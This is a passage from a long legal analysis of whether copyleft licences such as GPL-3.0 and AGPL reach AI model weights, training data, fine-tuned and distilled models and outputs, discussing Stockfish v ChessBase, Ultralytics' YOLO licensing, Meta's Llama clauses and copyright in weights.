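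The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, also calls training data the source code of a neural network, because it is "how the model gets programmed". A participant in *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, objects that a trained model isn't analogous to binary code, because its mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the data. That is a poor distinction, because a compiled program's operations are exactly defined too.

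In Stallman's view, the company must hand over the support records and any fine-tuning script it wrote or altered. It would presumably also have to hand over the laboratory's training data and code, since both rounds of training produced the fine-tuned weights. A milder version would require only the records, on the grounds that anyone with them and the laboratory's weights can repeat the fine-tuning.

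Support records contain names, addresses and complaints, and in many countries the company could not lawfully publish them. Under section 12 of GPL-3.0, a licensee who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation may not convey the work at all. The company would then have to drop the app, clean the records, train on something else, or go back to selling access from its own servers. A strict view of source therefore gives companies one more reason to host, unless the laboratory has chosen the AGPL.

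The practical objections are serious, and Allbery himself listed them in an earlier message to the Debian mailing list (2025). The data is often huge, retraining takes a lot of computing, and without retraining nobody can be sure that the data supplied is what the model was trained on. Even retraining may not give the same weights, because training usually involves some randomness. Pappacoda notes that the largest Debian package is 1 gigabyte, while the original dataset for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was 40 gigabytes. But another project has trained the smallest GPT-2 in 20 minutes, so Debian may soon be able to retrain small models.

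Allbery's experience with GNU Backgammon counts against his own position. He often patched the program's ordinary code but never thought of changing the training data and "recompiling" the network. If a network's maintainer never wants the training data, it is hard to call that data the preferred form for modifying the network, at least in that case. Stefano Zacchiroli, who looked into the case, reported that the training program was said to be available under GPL-3.0 and the training data without any licence.

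### Weights as data beside the program

The GPL on an inference program perhaps does not cover the weights the program loads, just as the GPL on a word processor does not cover the letters people write with it. A contributor to the chess forum thread *It's not that complicated. Who said FF2 was an ongoing GPLv3 violation?* supports this with the GNU Project's FAQ on the GPL. According to the FAQ, when a GPL interpreter merely runs a program, that program is just data to it, and the interpreter's licence cannot limit what data people use.

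If that is right for models, a company that trained its own network from scratch and shipped it with the laboratory's GPL inference code would have to provide source only for the code. The company with the support records, however, started from weights that the laboratory had released under the GPL. "The Program", in the *GNU General Public License*, means any copyrightable work under the licence, which can include data. Calling the weights data therefore does not take them out of the licence, and the question is again what the preferred form of that data is. The argument helps people who add weights to somebody else's GPL code much more than people who fine-tune GPL weights. If a laboratory labels a whole release "GPL" without saying which files it means, the company can argue that only the code is covered.

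Some free-software developers reply that weights may look like data but determine what the software does. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on Zhou's draft policy for Debian, gives the example of a program that helps to moderate a website, where the model drives the decision on each comment. Stallman wrote in a mailing-list reply (2023) that the choice between "data" and "object code" is not crucial, because models help control a system's behaviour and so ought to carry a free licence. This is reasonable as an ethical argument but too broad as an argument about the GPL, because an interpreted program also controls what the interpreter does, and the GNU Project still treats it as data.

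### Training data that nobody published

Suppose the laboratory releases its weights under GPL-3.0 but, like most developers, never publishes the training data. In a draft policy he discussed on the Debian mailing list, Zhou (2019) called a freely licensed model with unknown or non-free training data a "ToxicCandy" model.

A recipient who regards the weights as object code cannot demand the data from the laboratory, because the licence binds people who need the copyright holder's permission and the laboratory is the copyright holder. The licence does bind anyone else who distributes the model. Ian Jackson, another Debian developer, concluded on the Debian mailing list in 2018 that such models are probably not redistributable, because every distributor must supply source that none of them has. The GPL makes no general exception for distributors who never received the source. People who share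 copies occasionally and without charge may pass on a written offer of source that came with their copy, but here the laboratory made no such offer.

A court seems unlikely to go that far. The laboratory would have to complain that the company failed to supply something the laboratory itself withheld, and a judge would probably infer permission to pass on the weights as the laboratory published them. That inference would not protect a distributor if the laboratory had built its model on someone else's GPL weights. The earlier developer did not withhold the source for the laboratory's additions, so it could still object.

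The company has its own support records, so it can't claim that supplying them is impossible. But it could point out that the laboratory published only weights under a licence that requires source, and so appears to regard weights as the source. A laboratory that withheld its own data can hardly insist that its licensees publish theirs. This may be the company's best argument, and a laboratory could answer it only by publishing its training data or by stating beforehand that the source includes data. Allbery argues that data is the source even if the original developer never kept it, because source should give users more than an equal footing with that developer. The GPL doesn't clearly support him there, because it defines source as the preferred form for making changes, and nobody can prefer data that everyone has lost.

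### Stockfish v ChessBase

A dispute over a chess engine came closest to testing these arguments in court. Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that finds strong moves, and its developers publish it under GPL-3.0. In early 2021 the German company ChessBase began to sell an engine called Fat Fritz 2. *Statement on Fat Fritz 2*, by Stockfish's maintainer VandeVondele, describes it as a copy of Stockfish with a new neural network and a few changed lines, which covered the engine's name, the list of authors and a few parameters. According to the statement, ChessBase considered the network's weights proprietary.

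VandeVondele accepts that anyone may sell Stockfish, but he argued that a seller must provide all the information needed to build the program. He complained that ChessBase published the matching code only after a warning and never published the weights. This is a stronger argument than the general claim that the GPL extends to any network used with GPL code, because a customer who receives the network as part of the program cannot build what they bought from the code alone.

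In *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, published by the free chess site Lichess, which had joined Stockfish in criticising ChessBase, the company's owner, Matthias Wüllenweber, admits that it broke the licence, but says it did so by mistake and only briefly. The original version tied the network to the engine so that nobody could use the network elsewhere, which he calls "a clear violation". ChessBase then released Fat Fritz 2 SE with the licence text, source code and what looked like a different and weaker network.

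The lawsuit depended more on a second product, the Houdini 6 engine, than on the network. ChessBase had sold Houdini 6 since 2017, and somebody anonymously posted what they claimed was its code. A Lichess developer found more than 1,000 lines in it that were plainly the same as Stockfish's, including comments that still contained Stockfish's name. Six weeks after their first letter, the Stockfish developers sent another that permanently ended ChessBase's licence. ChessBase recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and stopped selling Houdini 6, but it kept distributing software based on Stockfish. In July 2021 the developers sued in Munich to enforce the termination, as they explain in *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*.

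Drukarev (2021), in *Stockfish vs. ChessBase and What it Means for GPL v3*, asked the American open-source lawyer Heather Meeker whether the GPL required ChessBase to disclose its weights. She said the industry widely accepts the Free Software Foundation's view of linked code, though courts have not thoroughly tested it. Applying that view to weights goes further, she said, because GPL code usually relates to a model as software relates to data. She called it "a tenuous position" to claim that GPL code requires the resulting models to be under the GPL. The Foundation says that the GPL cannot legally cover a GPL program's output.

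Meeker's last point is persuasive for a model that someone made by running a GPL training program, since the model is the program's output. It is less persuasive for Fat Fritz 2, because ChessBase sold the engine and the network as one product. Her doubt also doesn't help a company that fine-tunes weights already under the GPL.

She also thought the case might test the GPL's termination rules. Under GPL-3.0, a first-time violator who corrects the violation within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice regains the licence permanently. If ChessBase did not have to disclose the weights, its corrected product might have complied in time, and the second product would then matter more.

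At the hearing on 4 July 2022, the judge, Elke Schwager, made no ruling, but she indicated that the developers could end the licence and that ChessBase would have to prove that Houdini did not come from Stockfish. Her main concern was how to word an order that a bailiff could enforce when Stockfish's code keeps changing. Neither Lichess nor Doggers, in *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*, reports any remark by her about the network.

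The two sides settled that November. According to ChessTech's *Chessbase won’t have Stockfish for a year* (2022), ChessBase admitted that it had not complied with the GPL and agreed not to distribute Stockfish until 7 November 2023, after which it would get its licence back. Each side paid its own costs, and Stockfish did not seek damages. ChessBase promised to appoint a compliance officer and to list its products that contain free software. For future breaches it must pay a penalty to the Free Software Foundation Europe, which is separate from the American foundation, as FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022) explains.

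One clause, which Chessengeria reproduces, requires any network that ChessBase offers for use with Stockfish to be under GPL-3.0 or a compatible licence, whether ChessBase compiles it into the program or the program loads it at startup. The developers had wanted this from the beginning, and it prevents ChessBase from avoiding the requirement by moving the weights into a separate file.

But the clause is one company's promise, and ChessBase may have agreed to more than the law required in order to get its licence back. The clause does not bind other sellers or courts. It also concerns the network's licence and doesn't mention training data, so ChessBase could publish the weights under the GPL, withhold the chess positions it trained them on, and argue that it had complied. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022) reports that the settlement named the Conservancy, a New York non-profit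 that supports free software, to check ChessBase's future source releases. The Conservancy might therefore have had to decide what a network's source includes, but its view would not have bound anyone else either.

The dispute also differed from the laboratory's case because ChessBase added its own network to GPL code, while the company with the support records takes GPL weights and trains them further. A ruling against ChessBase would have shown that a network can belong to a GPL program, but not necessarily whether the source of that network is the weights or the training data.

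### What the free-software organisations ask for

In 2025 Debian came close to voting on whether to accept models released under a free licence but without their original training data or training program. Zhou's proposal, made that April in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have kept such models out of "main", the part of the archive that Debian counts as its free system. Eight other developers supported it. According to its appendix, almost no useful model could then enter main. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May because he thought the community was not ready and wanted first to search the archive for existing packages that it would affect. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew a competing proposal that had too few supporters. Debian did vote on AI in August 2026, but that resolution (2026) concerned contributors' use of language models in their own work.

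Even such a rule would not settle what the GPL requires. Mahinovs points out that Debian is already stricter than the GPL, because it wants the source on its own servers, while the GPL can allow a promise to send it instead.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The Definition adopts the idea of a preferred form for modification and lists three components: the weights, the code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not release data that they cannot share. To meet the Definition, the company would have to publish the weights, the fine-tuning code and a careful description of the support records, but not the records themselves. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against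 OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, reports that at least 20 organisations had endorsed the Definition, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation. It is a standard for who may fairly use the words "open source" and isn't a term of any licence, though a court might use it as evidence of what people in the trade expect.

Kühn (2024) of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the Initiative had dropped the demand for training data because no existing system could meet it. Ai2's Olmo models, which come with their training datasets, suggest that the demand can be met. Kühn believes that public, freely licensed training sets are the ideal and preferred form for modifying a language model, but he does not know whether respect for users' rights requires them. He writes that compressing data into a table of numbers is philosophically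 much more complicated than compiling a program, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

The Free Software Foundation wrote the GPL, so its opinion carries the most weight here. In its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the Foundation announced its preliminary conclusion that a machine-learning application is free only if the software is free and the training data and related scripts respect the same freedoms to use, study, change and share. In March 2026 the Foundation urged Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. It based that appeal on Anthropic's use of a book whose copyright the Foundation holds, not on the GPL's definition of source.

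The Free Software Foundation's staff have been more cautious about the definition of source code. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz want users to be able to retrain a model from scratch, but they also state that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code. They call this work in progress, so it may change. For now, if a laboratory tried to use the GPL to get a company's records, the company's lawyers could quote the Foundation's own staff to argue that training data is something a free model ought to have, not something the GPL already requires.

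## Which new models and outputs a licence reaches

A company that ships a model, or hosts one under the AGPL, has obligations to the laboratory only if that model counts as the laboratory's work or as something based on it. Most of what companies sell falls somewhere between a renamed copy of the weights file, which clearly counts, and a model trained without the laboratory's files or its models' outputs, which clearly doesn't.

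GPL-3.0 uses the term "based on" where people usually say "derivative". A work is based on a program if it results from modifying the program in a way that needs copyright permission, so the licence's reach depends on copyright law. If copyright law lets a company do something without asking the laboratory that released a model, the result isn't based on that model in this sense, however much the company gained from it.

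Model licences can define derivatives more widely than copyright law does, because they can rely on contract as well as copyright. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes a draft clause whose "Derivative Materials" include any model developed by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or output to get similar behaviour. This definition applies whether or not anyone copied the original. However, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

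Chae and colleagues point out that the range of possible derivatives is much broader for models than for software, where terms such as modifying and linking are fairly well defined. Derivatives of a model can include fine-tuned models, outputs, models distilled from those outputs, and groups of models that work together as agents. The GPL's test gives different results across this range. The test applies only if copyright covers weights, which is doubtful, but the following cases assume it does.

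### Quantised, fine-tuned and merged models

The GPL's duties apply to the unmodified program as well as to works based on it, so they apply to a quantised copy that a company ships, whether or not quantising counts as modifying. That question matters only to someone who hosts a model under the AGPL. The company would also have a weak claim that the copy is something new because rounding changed nearly every number in the file. Compiling changes nearly every character of a program, and nobody thinks that removes the licence.

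Fine-tuning is a slightly harder case. The company copies the laboratory's whole file, keeps the network's design and adjusts the weights, which is adapting a work in any ordinary sense. But long training can eventually replace every weight, and copyright protects a particular expression, not an ability to answer questions. That argument might help a company that used the laboratory's weights only as a starting point and then trained for months on far more data than the laboratory had, but it is unlikely to help one that fine-tuned an already fluent model on a few years of support records.

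A company that fine-tunes a GPL model cannot apply the licence only to the laboratory's part of the result. Under section 5 of the *GNU General Public License version 3*, the licence applies to every part of a modified work, "regardless of how they are packaged". Duan and colleagues note that a derivative of a derivative is probably still a derivative, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's fine-tune of a GPL model probably has the same duties as one that starts from the original.

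The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average their weights. Each weight in the result depends on both originals, which are then hard to separate. The GPL's exception for aggregates of separate works probably doesn't cover the result. Under Duan and colleagues' rules, the exception doesn't cover a similar technique, in which several parties pool their weights, because the inputs do not remain intact. The same reasoning applies to a merge.

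If one parent is under the GPL and the other under the MIT licence, the company must ship the merged model under the GPL. If the other parent's licence bans commercial use, the company can't lawfully ship the merged model, because the GPL forbids extra restrictions and the other licence requires one. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* calls two licences incompatible when nobody can satisfy both at once. The company might avoid these restrictions if the laboratory's model made up only a tiny part of the mixture, since copyright generally doesn't cover trivial copying, but it is unclear what share of an average would count as trivial.

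A company can't safely ship any of these changed copies as a closed product, but it can still use them privately or host them under plain GPL-3.0.

### An adapter sold on its own

For customers such as the hospitals that insist on running a model themselves, the company could train a LoRA adapter on its support records and sell only that small file. Each hospital would download the GPL model from the laboratory and load the adapter into it.

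The company has a reasonable argument that the GPL doesn't cover the adapter. The file contains none of the laboratory's weights, so it is hard to show that the company copied from the model. A hospital that combines the adapter with the model makes a covered work, but it has no obligations for doing so unless it conveys the result. Only the laboratory passes on copies of the model in this arrangement.

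The laboratory could reply that section 5 sets conditions for conveying either a modified program or only the changes that produce it from the original. The second case closely matches a LoRA adapter, which is a compact record of what to add to the original weights. But the conditions bind only a company that needs the permission section 5 grants, so the laboratory would first have to show that selling the adapter requires its consent as copyright holder.

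Developers have argued for years about the same problem with plug-ins, which are add-ons that a larger program loads. The Free Software Foundation believes that a program and its plug-in form a single work if they call each other's functions and share data structures, but remain separate if the program merely starts the plug-in and they don't exchange data closely. It concedes that judges will ultimately decide. The German free-software law institute ifrOSS takes a similar view in *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?* Software that communicates through the usual channels between independent programs generally stays outside the GPL, but a closer connection can create a derivative work, especially if it affects the structure of the components.

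An adapter does badly on both tests because it is very closely connected to the model. The software that runs the model either adds the adapter's results to the model's own calculations at layer after layer, or merges the adapter into the weights before the model runs.

However, these tests apply to combined programs, and the company sells only one half. The Foundation objects to a similar arrangement in its FAQ, where one company writes a proprietary file and another distributes GPL software linked with it. It warns that allowing this would "make a hole in the GPL big enough to drive a truck through". But nobody distributes the linked pair in the hospital's case, so the GPL may still allow the arrangement.

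The company would lose this defence if it put the adapter and the model in one installer. It would then be conveying the model, and the GPL's exception for aggregates excludes works that are "by their nature extensions of the covered work". An adapter that does nothing without the model is clearly such an extension. An adapter sold alone is therefore the first product so far that the company has a real chance of closing, though a cautious lawyer wouldn't call it safe.

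### Text and images that a model produces

Under section 2 of GPL-3.0, the output from running a program falls under the licence "only if the output, given its content, constitutes a covered work". The Free Software Foundation's FAQ explains that copyright law gives a program's author no say over what people make with it from their own data, so the licence covers output only when the program copies part of itself into it.

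Bison, a GNU tool that writes parsers (code that analyses structured text), copies a standard parser into each file it generates. The GPL would have covered that part of the file if the Foundation hadn't granted an exception, which it did because comparable tools already allowed closed use. Another tool, gperf, generates code for looking up words in a list. The GNU Project's *The Copyright of the Output* explains that only about seven lines of gperf's own source code end up in the result, too few to matter. Nearly all of the user's input file is also copied, so the copyright status of the output depends on the input. The Foundation's FAQ adds that an author can't extend the GPL to a program's output by making the program insert its own text for no practical reason, because the user could simply delete that text.

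Text generated by a language model contains none of the model's weights, so a company that runs a GPL model and sells the resulting reports is selling nothing that the licence covers. This is why the warnings to disclose source disappeared when Duan and colleagues' hypothetical seller switched from selling access to selling generated text. Selling outputs, whether text or images, escapes most software licences because their conditions depend on somebody copying or passing on the program, and a customer who buys an output receives no part of the program.

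A compiler's output comes almost entirely from what the user put in, but a model can write three pages in reply to a ten-word question, and most of the substance must have come from its weights. That difference doesn't help the laboratory claim rights in the answer, because the laboratory didn't write it. If the answer closely reproduces someone's work, that person probably wrote part of the training data.

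In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, mjbommar, a participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes building a tiny network of five million parameters that memorises and emits the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, which is under GPL-2.0. mjbommar published the weights under the MIT licence and asked whether any encoding could override the kernel's terms. That seems very unlikely. The emitted code is a copy of the kernel, whatever licence the model carries, and there is a good case that the weights are a compressed copy too.

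The toy model is a deliberately extreme example, but mjbommar cites research showing that large models also memorise and repeat parts of their training data. A company that sells a model's output can therefore face no claim from the laboratory that released the model and still infringe the rights of people whose work was in the training data. The risk is probably small for answers to support questions and larger for generated code.

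### A new model distilled from the answers

If the GPL doesn't cover a model's answers, it is hard to see how it could cover a new model trained on them. The company could ask the laboratory's GPL model a million support questions, train its own small network on the answers, and ship that network in a closed app.

The laboratory could argue that distillation amounts to copying. Someone who holds the weights can train the new model to match the probabilities that the old one gives to every possible next word, which convey much more information than its finished answers do. According to the first post in the forum thread on distillation, a model's owner may regard this as a type of copying, "although legally it may not be copying". Copyright generally allows people to write a new program that does what an old one does, and a distilled model seems to fit that description. But a distiller who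 builds the new network from some of the old network's layers has copied those layers, and is in the same position as someone who fine-tunes.

DeepSeek's distilled models show how inheriting licence terms through weights differs from inheriting them through outputs. DeepSeek made these models by further training other developers' models on answers from its own. Chae and colleagues note that the distilled models carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the original base models. The base models' terms come with the weights. The answers came from DeepSeek's own models, and it chose to attach only the MIT licence.

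A developer who wants a licence to cover distilled models therefore needs a clause that mentions them. The forum thread is about whether an open-source licence may contain one. The draft clause would let people distil the model freely but require anyone who distributed the result to use the same licence. This might conflict with criterion 6 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, and criterion 9, which forbids restrictions on other software distributed with the licensed program.

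One participant thought the clause didn't obviously break either criterion, since it requires the same licence only for a particular kind of new model. Another compared it to graphics software whose maker claimed rights over every picture people drew with it, which nobody would accept as open source. Someone replied that the clause doesn't cover ordinary outputs and applies only when somebody has downloaded the model, agreed to the terms, used the model to build a substitute and then distributed it. Another contributor thought criterion 6 was no obstacle but found criterion 9 unclear.

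The graphics comparison seems too harsh, because a distilled model can replace the original, while a picture can't replace the program that drew it. Copyleft exists to prevent closed replacements. Still, the clause would restrict how people use material in which the laboratory may have no copyright, so the open-source community's hesitation is reasonable. The thread reached no agreement.

Even the clause's defender doubted that it would deter many people. Someone who distils a model through another firm's hosted service, or from answers posted on the web, may never have received the model or seen its licence, so there may be no agreement to enforce. Proving that a small model came from a particular large model is also expensive. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way, which makes the proof harder.

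### The output clauses in Meta's Llama licences

Meta's Llama 2 licence, as quoted by Duan and colleagues, forbids using the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the same restriction applied to Llama 3, but from Llama 3.1 onwards people may train other models on the outputs if they include the correct attribution.

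*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) marks up the differences between the two licences. The Llama 3 licence required anyone who used the model to build and distribute another model to start the new model's name with "Llama 3". The Llama 3.1 licence extends this rule to people who use only the model's "outputs or results", and shortens the prefix to "Llama". Llama 3 also required anyone who distributed a product that used the model to pass on the licence and display a "Built with" notice, whereas Llama 3.1 requires this only if the product contains the model. A distilled model contains no Llama weights, so only the naming rule seems to apply to its developer.

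Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also contain the naming clause. It applies when the new model is "distributed or made available", which could well include hosting. It doesn't require anyone to release weights, code or data. The company could therefore train a support model on Llama 4's answers, keep it closed and sell it under a name beginning with "Llama". If it used the model only in-house, it probably wouldn't need that name.

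These terms may not extend to Meta's newest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta released it in October 2026. A company that wants to train on Muse Spark Open's answers would have to check that model's conditions.

Duan and colleagues use a small model, SmolLM-360M-Instruct, to show how uncertain such clauses are. Its developers fine-tuned it on data generated by Llama 3.1. Some might call this distillation, which could make the small model a derivative of Llama 3.1. Others might argue that the licence doesn't apply because the developers never used Llama 3.1 directly in training. The Llama 3.1 clause explicitly mentions training on outputs, which favours applying the licence whether or not the small model is a derivative. It is harder to tell whether the person who did the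 training ever accepted the licence. If one person generates a dataset with Llama and publishes it, and a stranger downloads it and trains on it, Meta has a contract with the first person but perhaps not with the stranger.

### Ultralytics and models trained with copyleft software

Weights are a kind of output, because a training program produces them. A dispute over YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, is mainly about whether a copyleft licence on the training program extends to the weights. Ultralytics, which publishes widely used versions of YOLO, releases its software and models under AGPL-3.0 and sells an enterprise licence to customers who don't want to open-source their projects.

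Few publishers read a copyleft licence as broadly as Ultralytics. It says that anyone who uses its code, architectures or training pipelines must either comply with the AGPL or buy its enterprise licence, even if they train their own model from scratch and use it only internally. In its view, complying means publishing the source of the entire derivative work, including the larger application, scripts, configuration files and, where applicable, the weights.

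Ultralytics has a strong claim that its licence covers the result when a customer fine-tunes its pretrained weights and ships the new model, since this is no different from fine-tuning the laboratory's model. The claim is less clear when a model is trained from scratch. The developer StephanST trained a model with YOLO software and released it under the MIT licence. merve, who works at Hugging Face, objected that a model built on an AGPL backbone (the main part of a network, which developers often take ready-trained) must also be under the AGPL. StephanST answered that the trained models were an output of the code, that he was distributing none of that code, and that he had started from random numbers rather than anyone's weights. merve called it a grey area and closed the discussion.

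StephanST has the better argument. The Free Software Foundation says that people may compile closed programs with GCC, its GPL compiler, because the copyright on a tool doesn't cover what people write with it. If a training program is like a compiler, as Stallman says, the trained model belongs with the dataset, which the customer supplied, and the training program's licence doesn't cover it.

Ultralytics' best reply is probably that the product of its training code contains the network's design, which Ultralytics worked out. A model file often records how the layers fit together as well as the numbers in them. But copyright protects the code that describes a design, not the design itself, and a short list of layers may be too slight to protect, like the seven lines from gperf. A file that included substantial pieces of the Ultralytics code would be more like Bison's parser.

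The claim about internal use conflicts more plainly with the licence, which puts no conditions on private versions unless people use a modified one over a network. Even then, only those users have a right to the source. An answer in *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use*, a thread on the Ultralytics forum, goes further. A developer planned to install a YOLO product on one client's premises and give that client the full source code. The answer said this would not be enough, because the whole solution, including the weights, had to be publicly available. Another contributor added that the work should be public from the outset. The AGPL requires neither. The client must get the source and may publish it, but nobody has to.

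Albumentations has the same business model as Ultralytics but reads the AGPL much more narrowly. Its library, AlbumentationsX, alters training images, for instance to give a model more varied examples, and is available under AGPL-3.0 or a commercial licence. The company says that using the library does not by itself put a model's weights or predictions under the AGPL, and that internal training alone requires no purchase. It also warns readers not to replace the licence's term "covered work" with "your entire project".

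This reading is somewhat more credible because it loses Albumentations sales. It doesn't fully answer Ultralytics, though, because a library that crops and recolours pictures has less to do with the finished model than software that defines the network and trains it, so Albumentations is giving up a weaker claim. Its advice to check what software accompanies a model is useful in both cases, since supplying weights alone is quite different from supplying a container or application that includes the AGPL library.

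The safest way for a company to make a closed product is to train a model from scratch with unmodified Ultralytics software, convert it to a format that other programs can run, and ship it without any Ultralytics code. The AGPL probably doesn't reach a model made this way. If the company also ships the Ultralytics code that runs the model, it must at least provide the source for that code, and it could face the argument that Stockfish's developers made against ChessBase, that the network is part of the program. Even a company that takes the safest course may get a letter from Ultralytics, and some companies will prefer to buy the enterprise licence rather than be the first to argue the point in court.

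## Whether a licence can bind users of weights

The laboratory can enforce the GPL only if it owns a right in its weights that the company would infringe without the licence. A contract binds people because they agreed to it, but a GPL publisher doesn't ask anyone to agree before downloading. According to the preamble of the *GNU General Public License version 3*, the developer instead asserts copyright in the program, then offers the licence as permission to copy, distribute and modify it. Someone who breaks the conditions has no permission, so the developer can sue for infringement. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the company doesn't need permission and can disregard the conditions, just as a publisher could disregard a notice forbidding copies of Shakespeare's plays.

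### How GPL-3.0 depends on copyright

Section 9 allows people to receive and run a copy without accepting the licence. It states that modifying or propagating a covered work without acceptance infringes copyright, so anyone who does either accepts the licence by doing so. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, that reasoning fails, and the company's fine-tuning isn't evidence that it accepted the licence.

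The licence's definition of modifying has the same effect, because it covers only changes that need copyright permission. If fine-tuning needs none, the company hasn't modified the laboratory's model in this sense, and its new weights aren't a work based on that model. The AGPL's network clause wouldn't apply either, since it covers only someone who modifies the program. The laboratory might argue that the GPL is also a contract, which the company accepted by its conduct, but only conduct that needs copyright permission counts as acceptance.

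Rights other than copyright could also support the licence. Section 0 extends the word "copyright" to "copyright-like laws" for other kinds of works, such as semiconductor masks (chip layouts), so a related right in weights might be enough.

### The argument that weights have no author

No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent but think copyright is less likely to cover weights than source code. They rely on *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley. That paper's argument concerns United States law.

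Henderson and Lemley start from the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-generated material, which requires a human to have had creative control over a work and to have formed its expression. The Office compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare doesn't choose the rhymes or the words in each line. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar. Researchers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets billions of numbers, and nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2.

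The Supreme Court left the human-authorship rule in place in March 2026 by declining to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The case is of limited use for weights because it concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own, and a laboratory would never say that of its model. It therefore didn't test how much human input is enough for copyright.

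Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are purely functional. American copyright doesn't cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. The obvious objection is that compiled programs are also functional, and unreadable, yet courts have treated copying them whole as infringement since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program derives from text that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument from function depend on the argument from authorship. If a court found a human author for the weights, the fact that they are functional probably wouldn't be enough to defeat the copyright.

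A laboratory might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights embody that selection. American law protects a creative selection of other people's material, but Henderson and Lemley point out that taking everything available on the web isn't creative, and that developers mostly filter the result automatically. Even with a carefully chosen dataset, it would be hard to show that the model is substantially similar to the collection, because one example may shape the model noticeably while another leaves no trace.

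The laboratory has a much stronger claim to its inference code, because people wrote it. The company can avoid that claim by running the weights with other software, as many hosts already do.

### The argument for protection

People training a model decide which sources to use and in what proportions, write sample conversations, rank answers by quality, and pick one checkpoint from many. They make some of these choices to shape things a reader would notice, such as tone or humour. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court held that a photographer can be an author. The photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light, although the camera formed the picture.

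The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the Copyright Office's standard also depends on creative control. But a photographer's choices are visible in the photograph itself, while a laboratory's choices are visible in a model's answers and not in its weights. Henderson and Lemley concede that researchers can train a model to favour a political viewpoint, but still consider this at least as indirect as prompting. The claim is probably strongest for a small model trained on examples its developers wrote by hand, and weakest for a large model trained on web pages.

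British law is more favourable to the laboratory. When a computer generates a literary work with no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. A laboratory that gathers data, rents processors and runs the training fits that description. The Act counts computer programs and tables as literary works, and weights might qualify as either.

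The laboratory would still have to show that its weights are original. British courts now ask whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to answer for a work that by definition has no human author. The government also consulted in 2024 on removing the provision. Even so, a company that ships a closed model in Britain can't assume that an American argument will protect it, because copyright law applies country by country.

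### Rulings on what weights copy

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model's weights copied somebody else's work, but neither decided who owns the weights. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters complained that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics. The Munich Regional Court agreed, because prompts could make the models reproduce the lyrics. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), it found that the lyrics "are reproducibly included in the models". In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

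The London and Munich rulings differ less than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests when it presents them as direct opposites. The London court had no evidence that the model had memorised a photograph, while the Munich court had the lyrics as evidence. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* notes that, under the London ruling, a model trained abroad avoids infringing British copyright only if it doesn't store or reproduce protected works. Getty's appeal was pending in February 2026.

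Neither ruling gives the laboratory a right against the company. If the Munich court is correct, the songwriters have a claim over the weights, and the laboratory can't give permission on their behalf under either the GPL or the MIT licence. The company could then comply with every term of the laboratory's licence and still infringe a songwriter's copyright by distributing the model.

A laboratory could try to use this reasoning by writing a text, training the model to memorise it, and claiming that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Henderson and Lemley consider this technically dubious and don't expect AI companies to try it, because those companies are denying in court that their models store the works they trained on. A small laboratory with no such lawsuits might be less reluctant. But its claim would cover only the planted text, and a company using the weights could train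 the model further until it no longer reproduced that text.

### Contract by click-through

A laboratory with no copyright in a model's weights could still ask people to agree to its terms before they download the weights. Henderson and Lemley report that most American courts enforce a website's terms if visitors had reasonable notice of them. Meta and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, already require such agreement for downloads from their official repositories. A licence file beside the weights is weaker as a contract. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a site merely links to.

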